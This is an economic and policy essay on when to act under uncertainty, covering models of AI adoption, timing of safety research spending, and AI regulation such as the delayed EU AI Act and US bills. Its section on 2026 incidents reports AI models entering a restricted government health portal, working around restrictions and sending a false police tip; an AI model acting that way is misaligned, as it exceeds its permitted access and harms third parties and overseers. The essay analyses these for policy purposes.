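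The dilemma is a reason to act early only if the cost of acting rises fast enough. If the filters cost $200 million next year instead of $100 million, the expected cost of waiting would be 0.4 × $250 million = $100 million, the same as acting now. With any smaller increase, waiting would be cheaper. Costs can also fall, as the cost of replacing CFCs did.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choices that people can reverse or correct later, such as cryptographic systems with replaceable methods.

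### If people learn simply by waiting

Several economists have recently built models of how fast society should adopt a risky new technology, with AI as their main example. They reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), every industry can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come. If μ is the chance they give to a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which one would appear if it is coming, then

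dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster and assume a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. Half of the industries using the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times an industry's output. The table shows the results of their formulas for technologies that improve 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

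| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Best share of industries using the slower-improving technology | Best share using the faster-improving technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

In the model, society should adopt the better technology more slowly because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and this damage grows almost as fast as discounting reduces it. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 billion a year has a present value of about $71 billion if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 billion if it grows by 3.8%. The result therefore depends on the damage being large and growing at close to the discount rate. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

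Firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve on this by keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

The case for delay depends mainly on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the model, twenty years without a disaster are equally reassuring whether every industry has adopted the technology or none has.

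### If people learn by using the technology

Gans (2024) assumes the opposite in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of people who use the technology, so people learn nothing about harms if nobody uses it.

Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period and a harm of 40 if the technology is dangerous. Without learning, society should use it only if the chance of danger is below 25%. The table shows the best level of use in the first period, ignoring discounting.

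| Chance of danger | No learning | Learning from use, and people can stop | Learning from use, but people cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full use | Full use | Two thirds |
| 27% | None | Full use | 45% |

At a 27% chance of danger, full use has an expected loss of 0.8 in the first period. But it also reveals whether the technology is safe, and stopping if it isn't makes the second period worth 7.3 on average. When people can't stop, they have to weigh the value of learning against the risk of being stuck, and partial use is best in both rows.

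Gans is more convincing about some harms than others. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and lost jobs among the harms that are hard to assess before people use a technology widely. Laboratory tests work better for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory.

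Economists had a similar argument in the 1980s, when critics of Arrow and Fisher pointed out that some information comes only from development. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this for offshore oil, since a company has to drill a well to find out how much is there. But biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development people need in order to learn. In Gans's model, use by 1% of people has only a 1% chance of revealing a real harm. If a trial that small would instead reveal most harms, society could learn from use without adopting the technology widely.

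In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow a product's immediate release or require a controlled trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

### A speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both by using it on a larger scale and by waiting. Their solution is a cap on how far a firm can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. For example, a city might plan to allow 1,000 driverless taxis this year and 5,000 next year, but keep the limit at 1,000 if accidents are more common than expected.

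The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the firm itself with the information it has. The firm may know more, but it also takes too much risk, either because others bear part of the harm or because it has an unusually large amount to gain from success. Such a firm will normally expand up to the cap. If it doesn't, it probably has private reasons for caution, and society benefits from its restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, no other policy does better in the worst case.

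The cap also avoids the time inconsistency that undermines promises not to rescue banks, because the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. But the proof assumes that the firm can't reverse its expansion and is more willing to take risks than society is. The regulator must also be able to measure the scale of use and enforce the cap. The theory doesn't provide a number for the cap, which depends on how dangerous the technology is and how fast people learn.

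### When firms compete

Competition can make firms release a technology too early or too late, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). In the paper's model, each of two firms can release a product now, or test it first and release it one period later. Releasing the product shows whether it is safe, and a firm can then withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm.

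Suppose both products rely on the same technology, which has a 30% chance of being unsafe. The whole market yields a profit of $100 million per period if the technology is safe and a loss of $300 million if it is not. A test would reveal any danger. A firm that releases first keeps 90% of the market when its rival joins later. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods.

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
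|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | $35 million | $7 million |
| Firm releases now | $43 million | $25 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release untested products and earn $25 million each. They would have earned $35 million each if both had tested.

Now suppose that no test works, an unsafe product loses $400 million and the first firm to release keeps only 55% of the market. A firm that releases alone has an expected loss of $11.5 million, while a rival that waits can expect to earn $31.5 million. Neither firm releases first, although each could expect to earn $10 million if both released together.

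The size of the first firm's advantage therefore strongly affects whether competition speeds up or delays release. The model also assumes that any danger becomes apparent within one period and that withdrawing the product ends the harm. If firms could not withdraw an unsafe product, those that released early would learn about the danger too late to avoid it.

### When waiting wins

Waiting is better when information will arrive soon, when people can get it without suffering the harm, and when the precaution will still work after it arrives. How long to wait depends on the damage done in the meantime. If the chemical in the first example does $50 million of damage a year, waiting is cheaper as long as the study takes less than three years.

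COVID-19 does not meet the second condition, because in March 2020 much of the evidence about the outbreak in England came from people who were already ill or dying. At Fukushima, only a huge tsunami could have proved the forecasts right. Geologists could have kept studying past tsunamis, but the plant would have remained exposed in the meantime.

The third condition matters most when a precaution takes a long time to put in place. If the filters arrived too late to prevent the $400 million of later damage, the expected cost of waiting would be $180 million instead of $60 million. Governments can sometimes avoid this problem by dividing a precaution into stages. In 1976, for example, American officials could have stored the swine flu vaccine and used it only if the virus spread.

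Someone also has to do the research. In the filter example, a study is worth paying for if it costs less than $40 million. A government that waits a year without a study will know no more than before, and the expected cost of buying the filters will have risen from $100 million to $120 million, because the chemical may have been doing damage all year.

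## When to pay for AI safety research

AI safety research is partly a study of the danger and partly a precaution against it. Finding out when a model deceives its users helps researchers understand the risk, and finding a way to train the deception out reduces it. Companies and governments can fund much of this work now or wait until models are stronger and the dangers are clearer.

### Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

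*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, sets out many of the reasons for working early or late on risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord's main reason for waiting is that the closer a danger is, the better researchers know what form it will take and which work would help. But a new field is easiest to steer at the beginning, and efforts to train and attract researchers bring benefits over many years. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so a hundred people can't do in one year what ten people would do in ten. Ord concluded that the following decade should go largely to building up the field, with more of the work on specific risks coming later.

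Since then, AI models have begun to do research, which strengthens the case for waiting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark that tests whether they can reproduce the results of research papers, and they reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Another reason to wait is that early results may be of little use if later systems work differently.

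The advantage of early research is that it protects people for longer. Suppose a lab can afford one small research programme and can run it now or after the next big advance in AI. Let e be the share of the total risk that comes before the advance, c the share of early results that still work after it, and g the number of times more productive research will be by then. Waiting removes more risk when

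g > c + e / (1 − e)

If a quarter of the risk comes before the advance and all early results carry over, research has to become at least a third more productive to justify waiting. If half of the risk comes before it, productivity has to double. But if a quarter comes before it and only half of the early results carry over, waiting is better even if research becomes slightly less productive.

### A condition for waiting

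Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out the condition for a larger programme. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Its main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose worked example has this period lasting 18 months with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The danger in any month is

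λ = (h + kv)e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a model of the current strength in use, k the danger of each further unit of progress, v the speed of progress and S the stock of safety knowledge. At the usual level of research, each month adds enough knowledge to reduce all later danger by 8.3%.

The lab normally gives 5% of its computing power to safety research. If it gave all its computing power, twenty times as much, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast, and halving the danger would still take almost three months. Gan assumes this relationship between computing power and learning speed rather than measuring it, but it reflects Ord's point that money can't fully make up for lost time.

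Suppose the lab can stop improving its models for one year, move the freed computing power to safety and then carry on as before. Pausing later is better if the extra protection after the pause exceeds the protection lost by waiting plus any extra danger during the pause itself. The table shows the best time to start and how far each pause lowers the 75% risk.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works by the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
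|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is about 3 points.

This result depends on the length of the pause. A full year of research at the start already removes almost 90% of the later danger, so tripling its productivity can't add much. But by a rough calculation with Gan's formulas, a small programme, such as a pause of a few days, is worth nearly a tenth more in month 11 than at the start if productivity triples and no knowledge fades. Someone deciding when to give a modest grant may therefore have a better reason to wait than a lab deciding when to pause for a year.

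A lab can still wait too long. In the model, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If productivity stays the same, a short pause after month 16.7 does more harm than good, because the lab would be running an already dangerous AI model while the lab learned, and there would be little danger left to prevent.

### Dividing a lab's computing power

Most labs will not stop for a year, so it is more practical to ask how much computing power they should give to safety at each stage. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same 18-month scenario. At the start, the lab puts 50% of its computing power into stronger models, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. A regulator lets the lab divert computing power from customers as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the period. The last three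 plans in the table use the full allowance.

| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

Spending early therefore lowers the risk by nearly 7 points more than spending evenly, at the same cost to customers. If the risk without extra research is 25% instead of 75%, the plan in the last row cuts it to 14%.

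Early spending does better partly because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. It also takes less service away from customers, since each percentage point of the lab's computing power provides less service when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. The plan is less front-loaded in chips than in percentages. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, so when the safety share falls to 5%, at about month 15, it uses roughly as many chips as the 29% share did at the start.

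Gan assumes that learning depends on the share of computing power used for safety, not on the number of chips. A lab that always uses 5% for safety would then learn no faster with eight times as many chips. This assumption is hard to believe, and it favours early spending. If part of the learning grew with the square root of the number of chips, the growth in computing power would no longer be a reason to start early. Rising productivity could also reverse the result, but only if it more than tripled over the 18 months.

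The fall from 75% to 51% follows from assumed risks, not from measurements of what safety research achieves. The AI Futures Project judged that strict oversight could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that oversight as a one-year pause and set the productivity of research to the value that would produce the 40%. Better timing helps little if research is much less productive than this. At a quarter of that productivity, with everything else unchanged, the usual 5% share would leave a 98% risk, and raising the share to 14.5% would lower it only to 97%.

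The computing power for safety could also come from capability research, which would slow progress. Gan finds that it should come from customers if they could use the freed chips as soon as the period ends, because any delay would then harm them a lot. But if a lab already spends more than about 64% of its computing power on research, slowing that research does less harm. At Anthropic, at least 73% of spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That share includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

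### How much is worth spending

Economists have also estimated how much society should spend in total. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value preventing a death. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation.

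In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction over ten years, and research could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Across the wide range of assumptions Jones considers, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases.

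The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's other numbers, at least in the March 2025 version. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per person, but eliminating all the risk that spending can remove, half a percentage point, would be worth only $50,000 per person. The formula appears to compare one year's cost with ten years' benefit. If the cost of all ten years is counted, no spending is worthwhile in the main example. Spending 15.8% would then be justified for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%.

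Large spending therefore still makes sense for anyone who accepts the median estimate of existential risk among surveyed AI experts, which was 5% or 10%. At a risk of 1%, the case for large spending depends on how well research works. If spending a year's GDP on research would remove 99% of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend would be about 2% of GDP a year.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026; first released in 2025) estimates that the most society should pay to eliminate even a 1% risk of doom is 10% or more of consumption every year. Giving researchers that much would be worthwhile only if they were sure to succeed.

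Such numbers depend partly on γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and which also affected whether better science justifies precaution. Suppose AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone at once, and the discount rate is 3%. Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept a risk of up to 45% if γ = 1, but no more than about 0.3% if γ = 1.5, because great wealth then adds little to the value of being alive.

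The result also depends on the level of consumption at which people would find life no better than death. The published results imply that people today consume roughly 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1, removing a 1% risk is then worth a little over 10% of consumption. If people consumed only 50 times that level, removing the same risk would be worth about 4%.

### What labs spend now

Actual spending is far below all of these figures, though nobody publishes a reliable total. Gan reports that Anthropic used rough labels to estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter. If 73% of that was for research, safety received about $240 million that quarter, a rate of about $1 billion a year, not counting salaries.

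Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Even if 6% of that went to safety, it would be $3 billion. The two companies together would then be spending about $4 billion on safety, while 1% of American GDP is about $320 billion. DT Next, an Indian news site, put one estimate of safety spending at 0.03% of what Jones thought could be justified. If that refers to 1% of GDP, the estimate was about $100 million a year, which is much too low for 2026.

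Counting publications is not a good substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that some labs' research appears in an index of papers while other labs' research appears on their own websites, so the share devoted to safety isn't comparable across labs.

Labs also spend much less on safety research than some of them have promised or some researchers have asked for. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, but it disbanded the responsible team the following year. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

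The gap is a good reason to spend more, but not to spend hundreds of billions of dollars immediately. The growth models assume that more money buys more safety at a known rate. But a field whose budget grew a hundredfold in a year would run short of experienced researchers, which is why Ord wanted to start training them early.

### Evidence from 2026

AI is already speeding up its own development, so safety research may also be cheaper later. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, according to a summary by Globaia, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

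But the agents worked on faults that people had already found and knew how to measure. Models are less reliable at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In a repeat of the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it. So it makes sense to pay people now to find faults and develop ways to measure them, and to leave more of the search for fixes to later models.

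Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research. If the 18 months in Gan's scenario shrank to nine and safety research did not speed up, the lab would end with half as much safety knowledge, and its final model would be about 2.2 times as dangerous. If safety research also went twice as fast, the lab would have as much knowledge as before. Safety work that AI speeds up less than twofold would fall behind, so it is the most urgent to start now.

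Leaving safety work until late can also delay a lab's products. Gan reports that Anthropic says it has postponed some releases, and at first restricted access to some models, to give its safety work time to catch up. Such a delay may cost less than retrofitting a nuclear plant but can still be expensive. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion a year on computing power, or about $4 billion a month. If a month's delay wasted a tenth of that month's spending, research with a one in ten chance of preventing the delay would be worth $40 million to OpenAI, even without counting any harm to users.

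## When to write rules for AI

A government can require AI companies to take precautions instead of leaving them to choose and pay for their own. Researchers disagree about whether it should do so now or wait until the dangers are clearer. Others want governments to hire experts and collect information first, so that they can write good rules quickly if they need them.

### Rules that produce evidence

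*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that waits for strong evidence may never get it, because AI companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because opponents can use the documents in court.

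Industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but the request may still be justified. People who wanted more evidence before the United States began vaccinating against swine flu in 1976 turned out to be right.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers do their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is an example of the first kind, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is an example of the second. Uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it makes a reporting requirement more useful. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering powerful models, having outsiders assess their risks and reporting incidents. By their count,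 the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, which was to set up a government institute that studies AI.

Like the study of the toxic chemical in the earlier example, reports are worth paying for only if they could change what a government does. They cannot do so if nobody at the regulator has the time or knowledge to read them.

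Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a different reason to act early. They argue that when a failure can spread through connected systems, the harm from delay multiplies, whereas the cost of acting early usually only adds up. A fault in one widely used AI model could affect banks, hospitals and power networks at once. They would therefore let regulators tighten safety standards when a study's interim test results are worrying, without waiting for the study to finish.

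Like the case for early lockdowns, this argument applies only to harms that cause further harm. A model that gives bad tax advice, by contrast, does only twice as much damage in two months as in one. Kolt and colleagues accept that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks.

The cost of an early rule can also compound. If a rule slows an industry's growth from 30% to 25% a year, the industry will be about a third smaller after ten years than it would have been. A requirement to send test results to a regulator is unlikely to slow growth that much, but a ban on training larger models could.

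### The case for waiting

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies option value to regulators. A regulator that waits can still act next year, when it will know more, whereas a badly designed law may be hard to repeal. Existing rules would still apply to AI in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and courts can already apply the laws on discrimination and consumer protection.

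The case for waiting is convincing for limited harms that courts can put right. If a company's hiring software rejects qualified women, they can sue, and the company can change the software. The case is less convincing for irreversible disasters. Rinehart answers that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection helps only if someone is looking and there is still time to respond, so this argument supports reporting duties better than it supports waiting.

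In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a Cato Institute paper, Joshua Levine argues on economic grounds for restraint in regulating AI. American states considered more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and passed fewer than 100. Levine worries most about the products that such laws would prevent from ever existing. He cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2% to 10% within a few years. If AI raised American output by 5%, a law that delayed the whole gain by one month would cost about $130 billion, far more than its paperwork could plausibly cost.

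Levine's evidence that regulation causes such delays is weak. He blames Europe's precautionary rules for the gap in venture capital investment, which was 165% higher in American startups than in the EU in 2023. Europe's many languages and smaller capital markets could also help explain the gap, and American companies dominated the internet long before the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018. His warning that complicated rules favour large companies is stronger, because a startup has to pay for legal advice out of much smaller revenues. He recommends that states first study how existing law applies to AI and let companies test products under temporary exemptions, as Utah does.

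### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare to write them quickly. It recommends reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better pay for technical staff. Recruiting experts and setting up secure channels for information take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

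These measures would cost taxpayers money but would hardly slow companies down. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed in 2024 and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

They also favour rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon. The government can then settle the details calmly in advance, and companies pay nothing if the event never happens. But the trigger has to come early enough to give companies time to comply. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and companies need a year, the trigger has to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level.

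A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed cost threshold can become a poor measure of a model's ability. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is faster than passing a new law but gives unelected officials more power.

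Their proposal has two weaknesses. First, they argue that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. This ignores the shortage of experts and other uses for the money, such as safety research. Second, a government could misuse its new powers. To guard against this, they say elected politicians should supervise regulators, and they leave broader emergency powers off their list.

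The three camps disagree more about restrictions than about information. Casper and colleagues want many of the same reports as Winter and Bullock, and Levine accepts that transparency can be useful if the requirements stay simple.

### What the EU's AI Act was expected to cost

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most ambitious early law on AI. Its most expensive duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as grading students or deciding school admissions. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep detailed records and maintain a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking their work.

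Estimates of the AI Act's cost differ enormously, partly because of who made them. The highest came from Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation. The centre belongs to ITIF, an American think tank that technology companies help fund. Mueller took his numbers from a study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had misused them. The Commission repeats its own estimate in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). A later figure from the German AI Association, an industry group, appears in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine.

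| Estimate | For the whole EU | For one company |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller | €31 billion over five years | Up to €400,000 |
| CEPS | No total used here | €193,000–330,000 to set up a quality system, then €71,400 a year |
| European Commission | €200–600 million a year, including checks | About €8,000 for documentation and providing information |
| German AI Association | None | About €300,000 a year |

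Mueller applied a compliance cost of 17% to all spending on AI, although CEPS expected only about a tenth of AI systems to count as high-risk. Correcting that error reduces the estimate from €31 billion over five years to about €3.1 billion, or €620 million a year, which is close to the top of the Commission's range. Even this is probably too high, because the 17% applies only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work.

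The dispute over the cost to a single company is mainly about the quality system. Commission staff left its cost out because most AI companies already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A large maker of medical devices probably does, but a startup with ten employees may not, so the average understates a heavy burden on some small firms.

### A delay six days before the deadline

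Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards for complying were not ready, and some countries had not chosen a regulator. The European Commission proposed that the duties start only once standards or similar guidance existed, with a final date in case the guidance never came. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a version with fixed dates, and the national governments followed on 29 June. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

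The Commission estimated that postponement would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year, because complying without standards would cost 34% more. That percentage comes from a survey with 44 responses. The published shares of answers are all multiples of one fifteenth, so only 15 or 30 companies can have answered the cost question. Two fifths of them gave no figure, and the Commission's average appears to count them as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57%. But companies that wanted a delay had good reason to exaggerate.

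Postponement also spares companies the ordinary cost of complying. By the Commission's figures, sixteen months of compliance without standards would have cost roughly €360 million to €1.1 billion, or between €0.80 and €2.40 for each of the EU's 450 million people. The delay was a good decision only if the protection people lost was worth less than this saving, and nobody has estimated the value of that protection. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, though Commission staff acknowledged that the delay could postpone the protection of fundamental rights.

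The timetable was premature because lawmakers set a date without knowing whether the standards would be ready. Nobody yet knows whether the duties themselves are premature, because they have never applied. Postponing the date before companies had to comply cost much less than retrofitting thousands of products would have. But companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than their rivals, and because the decision came late, others may learn to wait for the next postponement. Consumer groups had warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

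The law and policy scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, that changing a rule after learning more is a normal part of good regulation. The EU's experience partly supports them. Lawmakers made the change in only eight months, kept the rules already in force and added a ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. But the US government had also pressed the EU to loosen its rules, so learning was not the only reason for the change. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the standards, which would have let the date move without a new vote.

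The original impact assessment didn't cover one of the Act's most expensive duties, a requirement that companies teach their staff about AI, because lawmakers added it during negotiations. The Commission later estimated its cost at up to €223 million a year, more than the highest estimate of what the delay would save, and proposed replacing the requirement with encouragement from governments.

### The incidents of 2026

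On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later, and found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

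The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure of the Medicare breach had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the agency did. Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials in Canberra also caused some delay. The breach may also have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

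In October 2026, Anthropic described similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. The tip ended up as spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

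Small incidents can reveal a fault before it causes a disaster. A harmless valve failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, revealed a weakness that later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. These AI incidents also did little damage, and Anthropic took a costly precaution without a new law, which someone could cite as reasons to wait. But until a company reports an incident, the owner of the affected website can't check what else the model did, and other developers don't know to look for the same fault in their own models.

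A reporting deadline would solve only part of the problem. If the deadline is counted from the day a company discovers an incident, a company that monitors its models poorly can take months to discover it and still report on time, so a useful rule also has to require monitoring. Regulators would have to interpret the number of reported incidents carefully. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune, but a high count may reflect good monitoring, since a company that looks harder will find more.

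The incidents are weaker evidence for stricter measures. They show that models sometimes ignore restrictions and that companies can be slow to notice or disclose this, but not how likely a catastrophe is or whether a government licence would have prevented the breach.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy news site Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

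Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so before any harm occurs it would rely on testing and the power to block a model. Of the three, it is the closest to Winter and Bullock's approach. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

On the earlier assumptions about wasted computing power, a month's delay for approval would cost OpenAI about $400 million, and users would also have to wait. The delay would still be worthwhile if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that cost $400 billion. That chance depends on how good the government's tests are, which is a reason to build up testing before making approval compulsory.

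The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, contains the clearest measure that applies after a harm. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as breaching someone else's website. Liability also encourages caution beforehand, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay and a court can't compensate people who have died. The draft therefore adds precautions that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast models improve.

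Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. That delay is normal for a new agency, but it is as long as the whole period of danger in the AI Futures Project's example. If Congress passed the law at the beginning of such a period, most of the measures would not start until the end of it.

### Expected and observed progress

Companies also set their own thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on expected models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Days earlier, METR had estimated that a speed-up was already under way.

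A threshold based on expectations leaves more time to prepare. If a company waits until it has measured a dangerous speed-up, it may have to build its safeguards while the danger is growing. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check, and a company with a product to sell could persuade itself that the danger is further away than it is. METR found that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

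Lawmakers who write a similar trigger could use both kinds of evidence. Expected progress could be enough to require cheap measures, such as more testing and stronger protection against theft, so that a false alarm would cost little. A ban would be the most expensive rule, so it could require a measured result, which is the best evidence.

### Where the comparison with other crises is weak

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would reduce the damage from a $1 trillion AI disaster by a tenth. It breaks even if the yearly chance of the disaster is 1%. Central banks could estimate the chance of a banking crisis from past ones, but there has been no AI catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that estimating such a probability is not meaningful, because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." The lack of data is a good reason to distrust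 precise forecasts, but it doesn't favour waiting, because a government that rejects the rule to save money is assuming that the chance is below 1%, and it has no more data than its critics.

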